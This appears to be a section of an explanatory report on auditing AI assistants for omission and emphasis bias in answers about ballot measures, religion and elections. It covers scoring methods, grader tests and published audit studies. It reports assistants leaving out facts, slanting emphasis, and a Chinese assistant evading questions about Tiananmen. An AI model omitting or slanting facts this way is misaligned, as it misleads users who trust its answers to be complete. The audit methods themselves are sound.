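Every step of that procedure involves judgment, so critics can object that the list is just the auditor's opinion. A benchmark published in May 2026 shows how easily this dispute arises. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants mention religion when people ask everyday questions about grief, forgiveness, marriage or honesty. They took most of the questions from real ChatGPT conversations and added others from faith communities. They then had 1,125 Americans rate whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders.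 From 343 questions, they kept the 150 where people's expectations and the models' behavior differed most.

Each of 27 models answered each question once. A grader model, a language model that judges answers, gave the full score to any answer that named a faith, a practice such as prayer or a figure such as a rabbi. The average score was 0.084, so only about 8% of answers mentioned religion.

That low score was almost inevitable because the researchers kept the questions with the largest mismatch, so it doesn't show how often the models mention religion in general. People's expectations also averaged only near "maybe", and the survey asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, not one with an AI assistant. The paper's summary lists grief among the subjects where models rarely mention religion, but one passage in its results gives grief a relatively high score.

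One of the 150 questions is "How old is the universe?" On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.65 for human expectations and 0 for the models. GPT-5.4 answered that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and described the measurements behind the figure. Wingate and colleagues point out that the answer leaves out creation narratives and the long dialogue between cosmology and religious belief. A cosmologist would probably reply that nothing relevant is missing. Counting can't settle this disagreement, which is about whether an answer should include what many people expect to hear or only what bears on the truth.

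A related objection is that equal space can mislead when the evidence is unequal. Suppose the utility forecasts that bills will rise, and a campaign leaflet claims, without a source, that they will fall. An answer that gives each claim a paragraph makes the evidence for them look equally strong. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports a similar warning from Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and what is factually correct may not seem neutral to them.

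Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, avoid this problem by limiting their definition of neutrality to disputes about values. It covers whether to tax carbon, for example, but not whether the climate is changing. Even so, some participants complained of false balance. One wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" after reading an answer that gave a paragraph to each side of the school voucher debate.

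Scoring an answer against a list of views also means deciding whether to count each view equally or weight it by how many people hold it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only two of them, one held by about 61% of participants and one by about 5%, would score 33% with equal weights and 66% with weights based on prevalence. Equal weights ensure that leaving out a small minority's view still lowers the score noticeably, while prevalence weights avoid a large penalty for skipping a view that hardly anyone holds.

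### How to measure omission without an agreed ideal

The easiest way to answer these objections is to publish the list, with a source and a reason for each item. Critics can then dispute particular items instead of the whole audit. For example, Wingate and colleagues publish the question about the universe, so a skeptic can reject it and still accept the questions about grief.

An auditor can also let the two campaigns build the list. Each side nominates the facts it thinks voters need, and the other side may challenge an item only by showing that it is false or irrelevant. Some evidence suggests that opponents can agree on more than one might expect. Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four of 20 issues each and had them rate one AI answer per issue. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 for approval on both sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers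 with one short paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. However, these scores measure approval rather than completeness, and participants had no list to check the answers against.

Where the panels can't agree, the auditor can score the same answers under several lists. Suppose an answer contains four of the supporters' five facts and two of the opponents' five. It covers 80% of one list and 40% of the other, a difference of 40 points. If the supporters' panel then persuades the auditor to strike two of the opponents' items as speculation, the possible lawsuits and the possible building outside the city, the answer covers two of the opponents' three remaining facts, or 67%, and the difference shrinks to 13 points. A difference that remains large under both lists is much better evidence of bias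 than one that depends on two disputed items.

Comparing like cases avoids more of the dispute than any of these. If supporters and opponents ask the same question, evaluators can measure how much more often one group's answers include the electricity forecast without deciding how often it should appear. People who disagree about how much the forecast matters can still agree that the two groups are getting different answers.

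Comparisons between models also depend less than individual scores do on how finely the auditor divides the facts. Dejl and colleagues used two methods to score the same answers from five models. The best model scored 0.71 under one method and 0.83 under the other, probably because the first method divided the sources into smaller facts. But the same models ranked first and last for comprehensiveness under both methods.

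As with news outlets, though, a comparison can't reveal an omission that affects everyone equally. An audit should therefore report how often answers include each fact as well as the gaps, even though a low rate is a problem only to readers who agree that the fact belongs on the list.

### Scoring one answer

Once the list is frozen, scoring an answer takes four steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims and make each one understandable alone. "It would also need a lot of water" becomes "The planned data centers would need a lot of water."
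2. Match each claim to an item on the list, or mark it as off the list. Claims off the list don't affect the score, but if the same one keeps turning up, the next version of the list may need it.
3. Record whether each of the ten items is fully present, partly present or absent. "The measure could affect electricity bills" is only partly present, because it leaves out the direction of the forecast.
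4. For each item that is present, record its place in the order, the number of words it gets and how firmly the answer states it.

Matching an answer to the facts it should contain is difficult. Dejl and colleagues compared three automatic methods. The first extracts claims from the sources and the answer and tests whether one claim implies another. The second turns the content into questions and compares the replies drawn from the sources with those drawn from the answer. The third uses a single prompt to have a language model identify the covered and missing facts. In a manual check of 50 samples, the outputs were fully correct in 48% of cases for the claim method, 66% for the question method and 88% for the single prompt. However, the single prompt's quality depended more on which model ran it than the question method's did.

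Here is the record for one invented answer about the ballot measure:

| Place | Fact | Who stresses it | Words | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher electricity bills | Supporters | 40 | "Some residents worry" |
| 2 | Water use | Supporters | 20 | Stated as fact |
| 3 | Diesel generators | Supporters | 15 | Stated as fact |
| 4 | Lost tax revenue | Opponents | 45 | Credited to the finance office |
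| 5 | Sites next to homes | Supporters | 15 | Stated as fact |
| 6 | Construction jobs | Opponents | 25 | Stated as fact |

Supporters hold four of the six places, or 67%. To take order into account, the auditor can give each place a weight that falls as the reader moves down the answer. Engineers who evaluate search engines often use this one, where r is the place:

w(r) = 1 / log₂(1 + r)

The six places then have weights of 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. The supporters' facts at places 1, 2, 3 and 5 add up to 2.52, and the opponents' facts at places 4 and 6 add up to 0.79. The supporters' share of the emphasis is

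2.52 / (2.52 + 0.79) = 0.76

or 76%. If the same six facts appeared in random order, the supporters' share would average 67%, so their early placement accounts for the other nine points. With four facts out of six, the share could be anything from 51%, if the opponents' two facts came first, to 78%, if they came last.

These numbers depend on an assumption about how quickly readers lose interest. With a steeper weight of 1/r, the supporters' share would be 83%.

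Measuring by length gives a different impression. The supporters' facts get 90 of the 160 words, or 56%, because the answer spends more words on lost tax revenue than on anything else. But the wording weakens the supporters' case by presenting the utility's forecast as a worry of some residents. A good answer will make clear that a forecast is uncertain, so hedging isn't a fault in itself. The auditor should check whether the wording is weaker or stronger than the source justifies, and whether this happens to one side more than the other.

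Reporting order, length and wording separately is safer than combining them into one total, as it is with the placement of newspaper articles. A record like this also shows which facts are missing, while an overall rating, such as OpenAI's for "asymmetric coverage", may not.

### Tracing a missing fact to its source

The order of an answer may partly reflect the order of its source pages. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. They divided each source into thirds and used software to measure how similar in meaning the summary was to each third. On average, summaries were most similar to the first third. In 5.94% of cases, similarity to the first third exceeded similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05, which the researchers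 counted as primacy bias. In 21.86% of cases, the summary changed the overall tone of the text, for example from neutral to negative.

This is fairly weak evidence about current assistants. The models, GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open ones, are now old, and an interview often opens by introducing its subject, so even an ideal summary might resemble the beginning most. A more instructive result came from an attempt to fix the bias, in which a model was instructed to be mindful not to omit any portion of the text. Its summaries of product reviews became more similar to the sources overall, but the share with primacy bias rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. A provider that tells its assistant to cover everything may therefore make the imbalance worse. An auditor can check for such effects by recording where each item on the reference list appears in its source, since a forecast on page 14 of a utility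 filing may be left out for reasons unrelated to politics.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, detect omissions by altering the source instead of searching the summary. One of their examples is a meeting transcript in which a speaker mentions that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. The method works like this:

1. Change only that fact in the transcript, for example to "nearly two thirds".
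2. Ask a language model how probable the finished summary is, word by word, given the original transcript.
3. Ask the same about the same summary, given the altered transcript.
4. Compare the two. If the summary includes "three quarters", the change should make it noticeably less probable. If the summary doesn't give the figure, the change should hardly matter.

In symbols, the score is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

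where S is the summary, X the original source, X′ the altered one, and ℓ the average log-probability of each word or word fragment in the summary. A small Δ suggests an omission. Averaging over several replacements, such as "one half" and "one third", makes the score more reliable.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary contained the fact and the other left it out or gave only a vaguer version, such as "a large share" of schools. They measured AUROC, the probability that the method gives a higher omission score to a randomly chosen summary without the fact than to a randomly chosen summary with it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.764 to 0.825 across four models, while the best alternative that used only the text scored 0.640. When the researchers applied replacements meant for other examples, the method's score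 fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the method responds to the fact in question.

Much of the signal, however, comes from wording, because even a harmless paraphrase of the source changes the probability of a summary that repeats the original phrase. After the researchers subtracted that effect, the score was only 0.591 to 0.624. The method also requires the source text and a model whose word probabilities are available, and it doesn't identify which facts are worth checking. For the ballot measure, it might eventually help show whether an answer drew on the forecast in a retrieved page, but the auditor would still need the reference list.

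### What readers notice and what they can't

Researchers can ask people whether an answer seems biased, instead of checking its facts. In the largest such study, by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers by 24 models on 30 political topics (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). They saw the answers in pairs, without the models' names, and assessed their partisan slant. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all of the models leaned toward Democratic views. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

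This design needs no reference list, it uses full answers instead of multiple-choice quizzes, and agreement between the parties makes the result harder to dismiss as partisan complaint. But readers can judge an answer only by what they see and what they already know. Harrison describes an answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The answer argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people rated it as left-leaning. Most Americans know both missing arguments, and the answer openly took a side. But a voter who has never heard of the utility's forecast may think an answer that calmly covers taxes, jobs and water is complete. Seeing a second answer alongside it helps only if that one mentions the forecast.

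An answer can seem neutral because of what it leaves out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with another study's ratings of slant for the seven models and 15 questions that the two studies shared. People tended to judge models that covered more viewpoints as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality). With only seven models this could easily be chance, but one plausible explanation is that a bland answer that skips minority views gives readers little to object to.

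Experts with the source in front of them also miss a lot. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions, about the same share as for factual errors. People are probably more useful to an omission audit when they check for particular items from the list than when they judge whether an answer is complete. But this takes time, and an audit may involve thousands of answers, so most auditors will want a grader model to do the bulk of the checking.

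### Testing a grader model with planted omissions

*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are poor at detecting which parts of a text someone has removed, and that the task gets harder when fewer parts are missing. The models did substantially better when placeholders marked where text was missing, possibly because an unmarked gap gives a model nothing to attend to.

Fox and colleagues tested whether grader models share the weakness. They built 500 pairs of medical notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. They then measured how often each of eight simple grader designs rated the flawed note below the sound one, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. The graders scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones.

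Telling the grader to look for omissions hardly helped. Two designs that required a yes or no on both accuracy and completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but they also flagged 32% of the sound notes, so the instruction mostly led to more flags on notes of both kinds.

Having the grader list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one did help. Fox and colleagues' version with several separate steps flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of sound notes. Their single prompt, which told the model to follow the same procedure, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so even it missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. The same prompt did little better than chance on omissions when the model had no room to reason before it answered. The single prompt in Dejl and colleagues' comparison may have done so well because it too made the model list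 the covered and missing facts.

An auditor with a reference list has an easier task, because the list already exists. The grader doesn't have to answer "Is anything important missing?" It only has to answer ten questions such as "Does this answer tell the reader that the utility forecasts higher household bills?" The auditor still needs to know how often the grader gets these wrong, and can find out by planting omissions:

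1. Collect answers that people have read and confirmed to contain the electricity forecast, say 100 of them.
2. Make a copy of each and remove the forecast, along with every other trace of it. An answer that covers bills in its second paragraph may return to "these higher costs" in its last.
3. Have someone who didn't make the cut confirm that the fact is gone and that the text still reads naturally.
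4. Mix the originals and the copies, and give them to the grader one at a time without revealing which is which.
5. Count how often the grader finds the forecast in a copy that lacks it, and how often it fails to find the forecast in an original.

The confirmation in step 3 is essential. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their sound notes appeared in more than one place, and 44% of their attempts to completely remove a fact failed the later check. If a trace of the fact survives, a grader that reports it as present may be correct even though the test counts its answer as an error.

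Suppose the grader finds the forecast in 96 of the 100 originals and in 7 of the 100 copies. It then misses the fact in 4% of the answers that contain it and wrongly reports it in 7% of those that don't. The auditor should repeat the test for all ten facts, because a grader that recognizes supporters' facts more reliably than opponents' can make even-handed answers look biased. If the error rates are known, the auditor can correct for them later. The test should also include answers that mention a fact only vaguely, such as "the measure could affect electricity bills", because a grader that is accurate when a fact is either clearly stated or fully removed may well misjudge them.

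A grader that passes may still do worse on real answers, where the assistant never wrote about the missing fact, than on answers from which an editor has cut it. When Fox and colleagues moved from their planted errors to notes from commercial products, none of their thresholds for flagging a note carried over. Before relying on the grader's counts, the auditor should therefore have people score a random sample of real answers against the list without seeing the grader's verdicts, then compare the two sets of verdicts.

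## Testing assistants from outside with scripted queries

Once an auditor has a frozen reference list and a tested grader model, the quickest way to get answers to score is to send the assistant scripted queries, which are questions sent from a test account or a program. The auditor chooses what to ask, who appears to be asking, where that person appears to live and how often to repeat the question. Nobody has to hand over a private chat, but real voters may ask different questions or word them differently.

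### Designing the queries

The wording needs care because a question can give away the fact the auditor is checking for. "What would the data center measure do?" leaves the assistant free to choose among the ten facts. "Will my electricity bill go up if the measure fails?" can't show whether the assistant leaves out bills, because the question already mentions them. "Should I vote for the measure?" may show which facts the assistant presents as important to a voter, or the assistant may refuse to answer. Using several wordings makes the result less dependent on any one phrase, but each wording adds answers for the auditor to collect and score.

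An audit of an assistant's overall behavior also needs more than one topic, since an assistant that slights supporters of this ballot measure might slight the other side on rent control. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, took about half of their 24 topics from a public list of controversial issues and added current ones such as US tariffs. They named each topic after its Wikipedia article to avoid loaded terms.

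If the questions stay the same for months, any change in the answers must come from the assistants, from the news or from chance. MIT researchers used a fixed set of questions for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). They put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July through November 2024 and collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. However, a fixed set written in July can't cover an issue that comes up in September.

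The auditor must then choose between the consumer product and the programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly. An API is cheap and fast, and it lets the auditor request a particular version of the model. But its answers don't reflect the instructions that the provider adds in its app or the information the app has stored about the user. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a group at Princeton University, criticizes earlier audits for this reason. Its researchers had 160 people install a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. This is about as realistic as a scripted query can get, but it requires recruiting participants and protecting their privacy. Participants could hide any part of an answer before sharing it, and the hidden parts may well have been the most personal.

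Test accounts in the consumer app get the provider's instructions and search tools but lack a real user's history. The auditor should start a new conversation for every question and keep memory off, because earlier answers may otherwise affect later ones.

Place and language are hard to control in an audit. An auditor can name the city in the question, but that changes the question. Sending the query through a server in the city avoids this, though the assistant may not use the server's location. Each added place or language also multiplies the number of queries, which leaves less room for repeats. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, covered ten US states in English and Spanish, with 20 prompts per state and six models. The whole dataset is 10 × 2 × 20 × 6 = 2,400 prompts, so each model apparently answered each prompt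 once.

To test whether an assistant treats people differently, the auditor varies what the assistant knows about the user. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's February 2026 election. Changing a voter's policy views moved the models' party recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing demographic details moved them by 0.5 to 7 points. Minici and colleagues tried 16 combinations of age, sex, wealth and ideology and found no significant effect on which news outlets their models listed. The two results are compatible, because people who describe their policy views and ask for voting advice want an answer that fits those views, whereas there is less reason to tailor a list of news links.

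For an omission audit, the most useful details to add to a query are ones that shouldn't change which facts matter. Everyone in the city pays for electricity, so adding "I'm a Republican" or "I'm a Democrat" shouldn't affect whether the answer mentions bills. A third version with an irrelevant detail, like the houseplant in Hagar's experiment, shows whether the assistant is reacting to politics or to any extra sentence.

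Four wordings, two languages, three stated users and four assistants make 96 combinations, and running each one five times on each of ten days produces 4,800 answers. An auditor who can't collect that many should probably cut languages or wordings before repeats, because a single answer is weak evidence of how an assistant usually responds.

Spreading the runs over several days matters because both the news and the assistants change. But researchers have to send every version of the question each day, preferably in random order. If they send the Democrat's version on Monday and the Republican's on Thursday, and the utility publishes its forecast on Wednesday, the inclusion gap will reflect the change in the news between those days.

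The auditor should save each answer with the exact question, the time, the account settings, the model name and as much of the retrieval trace as the product shows. Saving copies of the web pages also helps, because the pages may change before anyone checks the result.

### Finding where a fact drops out

The retrieval trace lets the auditor say at which stage the utility's forecast went missing:

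1. Never searched for. The assistant looked up the text of the measure and the tax estimate, but none of its searches concerned electricity.
2. Not found. It searched for electricity prices, but the results did not include the forecast.
3. Not accessible. The forecast was among the results, but the page was behind a paywall, turned away automated visitors or failed to load.
4. Read but unused. The assistant received the text of the forecast and left it out of the answer.
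5. Used but placed last. The forecast is in the answer, after everything else. This affects only emphasis.

Suppose the auditor collects 100 answers and follows two facts through the traces:

| Answers in which the assistant ... | Higher electricity bills | Lost tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| searched for the subject | 75 | 90 |
| found a page with the fact | 65 | 86 |
| could open the page | 60 | 84 |
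| used the fact | 40 | 56 |
| placed it anywhere but last | 28 | 45 |

The inclusion rates were 40% and 56%. But once the assistant had opened the right page, it included each fact two thirds of the time (40 of 60 and 56 of 84). The whole difference arose before the assistant began to write, so an instruction to write more evenly would not address the cause. The assistant did show some bias in emphasis when it wrote, putting the electricity forecast last in 30% of the answers that included it and the tax estimate last in only 20% of the answers that included that.

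Real assistants differ a lot in what they search for. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026), a study of the 2026 Senate elections, found that 30% of Claude's answers involved a search for polls and only 6% a search for the candidates' positions on issues, while GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls. An assistant can still find a fact on a general page about the race without searching for it specifically, so the auditor should check the retrieved pages before attributing an omission to the search terms.

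Access to sources can matter just as much. In the Japanese experiment, all five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party in response to left-leaning views, and Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes the results to which sources the models could reach. An auditor who read only the recommendations might have concluded that the models were biased toward the party.

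If the trace is incomplete, the auditor can help the assistant past one stage at a time, using a new conversation for each attempt. One version of the question adds "including any effect on electricity bills", another gives the web address of the forecast, and a third includes its text. If the fact appears when the assistant has the address but not when it only has the hint, the search probably failed. Yu and colleagues located the losses in their German examples in a similar way. But the help also signals that the forecast matters, so these tests can't show that the assistant would have used it unprompted. To test that, the auditor can supply the forecast among nine other documents and ask the original question.

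None of this works for facts the model learned in training, because they leave no trace. There won't be many such facts about a local measure drafted last summer.

### Comparing three assistants with Google News

Minici and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash with Google News, a service that gathers articles from many outlets. At 8 p.m. on seven days in May 2025, they asked each model through its API for the ten latest English-language articles on each of 24 topics. They also looked up the same topics on Google News, with the location set to the United States. They collected 504 answers and 168 pages of Google News results.

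| System | Links over the week | Different outlets per topic, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,657 | 11.1 |

The differences from Google News were statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Claude, but not for Gemini. GPT-4o-mini drew on little more than half as many outlets as Google News, even though it supplied almost as many links, about 69 per topic over the week. Gemini supplied only about half the links it was supposed to. Minici and colleagues checked whether the number of links explained the differences, and their results didn't change.

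A count of outlets doesn't show how evenly a system spreads its attention among them. For this the researchers used the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of outlets that appear, xᵢ is how often outlet i appears, and x̄ is the average number of appearances per outlet. The formula adds up the differences between every pair of outlets, counting each pair twice, and scales the total so that 0 means all outlets appear equally often and values close to 1 mean that one outlet accounts for nearly all appearances.

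Suppose a system returns ten links about data centers from five outlets. If each outlet appears twice, all the differences are zero and G = 0. If one outlet appears six times and the others once each, the differences add up to 40 and G = 40 / (2 × 25 × 2) = 0.40. But the index doesn't count outlets that never appear, so a system that took five links from each of two outlets would also score 0. The Gini index is therefore only useful alongside the count of outlets.

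According to the paper's summary, the assistants allocate attention more unevenly than Google News, but only GPT-4o-mini had a significantly higher Gini index. The evidence for Claude and Gemini supports at most the claim that they draw on fewer outlets, and even that is uncertain for Gemini.

Minici and colleagues ranked the outlets in each system by how often they appeared and compared the ranks. Their measure, rank turbulence divergence, gives more weight to changes near the top, so a fall from 1st to 10th place counts for much more than a fall from 51st to 60th. They added a sign to show whether an outlet gained or lost. They treated values below 0.2 as negligible and values above 0.5 as strong divergence, as when an outlet leads in one system and is missing or marginal in the other.

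All three models showed *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* less than Google News did. Restricted access might explain why GPT-4o-mini showed less of the *Times*, which has sued OpenAI and blocks its crawler, but it is a weaker explanation for *The Guardian*, which had announced a partnership with OpenAI three months before the test. Claude favored official bodies and advocacy groups, such as the White House, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the American Civil Liberties Union.

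According to ratings by the website Media Bias/Fact Check, Claude and GPT-4o-mini chose outlets slightly further to the right than Google News did, and Gemini chose outlets slightly further to the left. The same website rated Claude's outlets a little less factual than those of Google News, but Wikipedia's editors rated all three models' outlets more reliable than those of Google News.

The study measured which sources the models offered but did not show that users missed any facts. Eleven outlets can report everything twenty do if most of them carry the same agency stories. Google News is also a selection, so comparing the assistants with it can show only that they select differently. The study also excluded local news, where a narrow choice of outlets could do the most damage because the city's daily paper may be the only one that covered the utility's forecast.

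### Audits before elections

Automated browsing is less artificial than querying an API. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used bots that clicked, scrolled and typed like people to send neutral questions to four search engines and two assistants before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. The bots worked from five European countries and 15 US counties. The researchers counted mentions of politicians, parties and issues in the results.

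Damião and colleagues used several baselines to judge what share of mentions each party should get. They compared the mentions with an equal split and, for Google and ChatGPT, also with the previous election, current polls and each party's share of news coverage. This is the same precaution as scoring an answer against several reference lists. In Europe, search results mentioned the radical right more than any of these baselines would predict. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it got more mentions than all other political families combined. ChatGPT also mentioned it most often, although the assistants were more balanced overall than the search engines.

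In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. Without the economy, which matters to nearly everyone, the figure was 62%, so one item on a list can evidently account for a good part of a result.

The study is much more informative about search engines than about assistants because it has about 4,360 pages of search results but only 205 assistant answers. The 128 European answers come to about 13 for each assistant in each country, and some of those were refusals. The researchers also used a country's main language in place of its location, which makes Austria hard to distinguish from Germany. An answer that warns against a party also mentions it, so a mention does not show that the assistant endorsed the party.

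Miyazaki and Thompson's study of the 2026 Senate elections is far larger. On each of the 18 days before the vote, they asked five models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the same simple question about each of the 35 races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five per model per race per day. The question was open enough that each model had to select what to tell a voter.

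Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own sites. Claude almost never cited either, and over half of its citations were to news. The most-cited news outlet was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and *The New York Times* for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

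The low overlap is striking, but it should be compared with the overlap when one model is asked the same question twice. If those two answers share only 30% of their sources, then 10% between two models is less remarkable than if they share 90%. Overlap in sources can also understate overlap in facts, since Yahoo republishes articles from other outlets, including the Associated Press. The study is strong evidence that the models use different sources, but to measure how much that changes what voters learn, the auditor would have to score the text of the answers against a list.

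Some evidence suggests that content differs between assistants. Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) tracked what ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok said about six races over two months. All four treated health care as important, but they differed in how much they emphasized prices, and Grok leaned Republican.

The Princeton group looked for differences in one assistant's answers to different users. Its 160 participants lived in five states with close Senate races. Each question was asked four times through their accounts in the last days before the vote, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two grader models rated each answer's slant from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican) without being given the memory setting. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same, so the researchers took the average difference between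 answers with and without memory and subtracted the average difference between repeated answers with the same setting.

Suppose the two answers given with memory on score 0 and −2, and the two given with memory off both score −1. Every answer with memory on differs by one point from every answer with memory off. But answers with the same setting also differ by one point on average (2 points with memory on, 0 with it off), so the memory effect is zero.

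In the actual data the effect was small, about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, but unlikely to be chance. On average, memory moved answers toward the participant's own party. The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial change in sources or tone, and the grader models found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasize. The results are preliminary, and because they come from a general rating of slant, they don't show which facts gained or lost space.

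The design of MIT's LLM Election Observatory would suit measuring what assistants omit and stress. The team puts a fixed set of questions to several chatbots every few days, varying the user's location, party and identity (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). It has not yet produced a finding about bias. The researchers said it was too early for definitive conclusions and that they were still working out how to analyze the data rigorously (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*). Collecting answers is now easier than analyzing them, and Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, which tracks consumer AI products daily, reports 274,931 answers.

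Results also age quickly, because companies replace their models within months:

| Audit | Models | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Damião and colleagues, 2024 | Copilot, ChatGPT with GPT-4o | GPT-4o is superseded, and Copilot has changed under the same name |
| Minici and colleagues, May 2025 | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | All superseded |
| ISD, 2026 | Muse Spark, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash | At least the Grok, GPT, Claude and Gemini models have successors |
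| Miyazaki and Thompson, October–November 2026 | Five models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | Recent |
| Algorithms+Elections Project, October–November 2026 | ChatGPT as each participant had it | Recent |

The older studies are therefore more useful for their methods than for their rankings.

### Checking the method against known censorship

An audit that finds no omission bias may have missed it. Medical laboratories check for this kind of error by running a sample they know is positive, and auditors can do something similar with assistants subject to state censorship in China. Rules that took effect in 2023 require public AI services there to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot became known for refusing to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

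The auditor lists the main facts about the Tiananmen crackdown, such as the declaration of martial law and the troops' firing on civilians. A second list covers an event that Chinese censors have less reason to suppress, such as the killing of protesters in Gwangju, South Korea, in 1980. The auditor then asks a Chinese and a non-Chinese assistant about both events. Suppose the Chinese assistant's answers contain 20% of the Tiananmen facts and 85% of the Gwangju facts, while the other assistant's contain 90% and 88%. The Chinese assistant is 70 points behind on Tiananmen but only 3 points behind on Gwangju, which leaves a difference of 67 points that its general brevity or ignorance can't explain and that a working method should detect.

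A refusal is easy to spot, however. "Tell me about the history of Tiananmen Square" is a harder test, because an assistant can answer fluently about the imperial gate, the founding of the People's Republic in 1949 and Mao's mausoleum without mentioning 1989. Such an answer is much closer than a refusal is to an answer about a ballot measure that never mentions bills.

DeepSeek has released many of its models for anyone to download. An auditor can run the same model the app uses on their own computers and compare its answers with the app's. This can help show whether an omission comes from the model or from a filter in the app.

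A method that passes may still be too crude to detect inclusion gaps in ordinary politics, which might be 10 points instead of 70. The auditor can test for this by instructing an assistant to leave out electricity bills in one answer out of ten for one group of users, then checking whether the audit detects the gap.

### How the test can distort the answers

Format alone can cause an assistant to leave something out. In 2026 *The Washington Post* put political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40%, and Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, in 50%. Gemini 3.1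 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers. Most of these models now have successors.

Critics objected that the *Post* had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. One critic repeated the test with the same instructions and got similar results. When the critic removed the word limit, GPT-5.5's share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and when the critic removed all the instructions, it fell to 34%. Claude Opus 4.8's share fell from 38% in the repeated test to 17% without the word limit and 9% without any of the instructions.

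The critic also dropped questions where most Republicans reject the supposedly right-leaning answer, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. On the remaining questions, the shares were 16% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude. But under stricter scoring, 73% of those same GPT-5.5 answers showed at least some preference for the left. With more room to answer, GPT-5.5 mostly stopped leaving out the other side but still favored the left. Much of the omission bias therefore came from the test, but an emphasis bias remained.

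The word limit does not fully explain the one-sided answers, since Gemini fit both sides into 30 words. A short limit can be useful if the auditor states what it measures. Thirty words can hold perhaps two of the ten facts about the ballot measure, so the test shows which facts an assistant prioritizes when it can't include them all. It is weak evidence of what the assistant leaves out of an answer of normal length.

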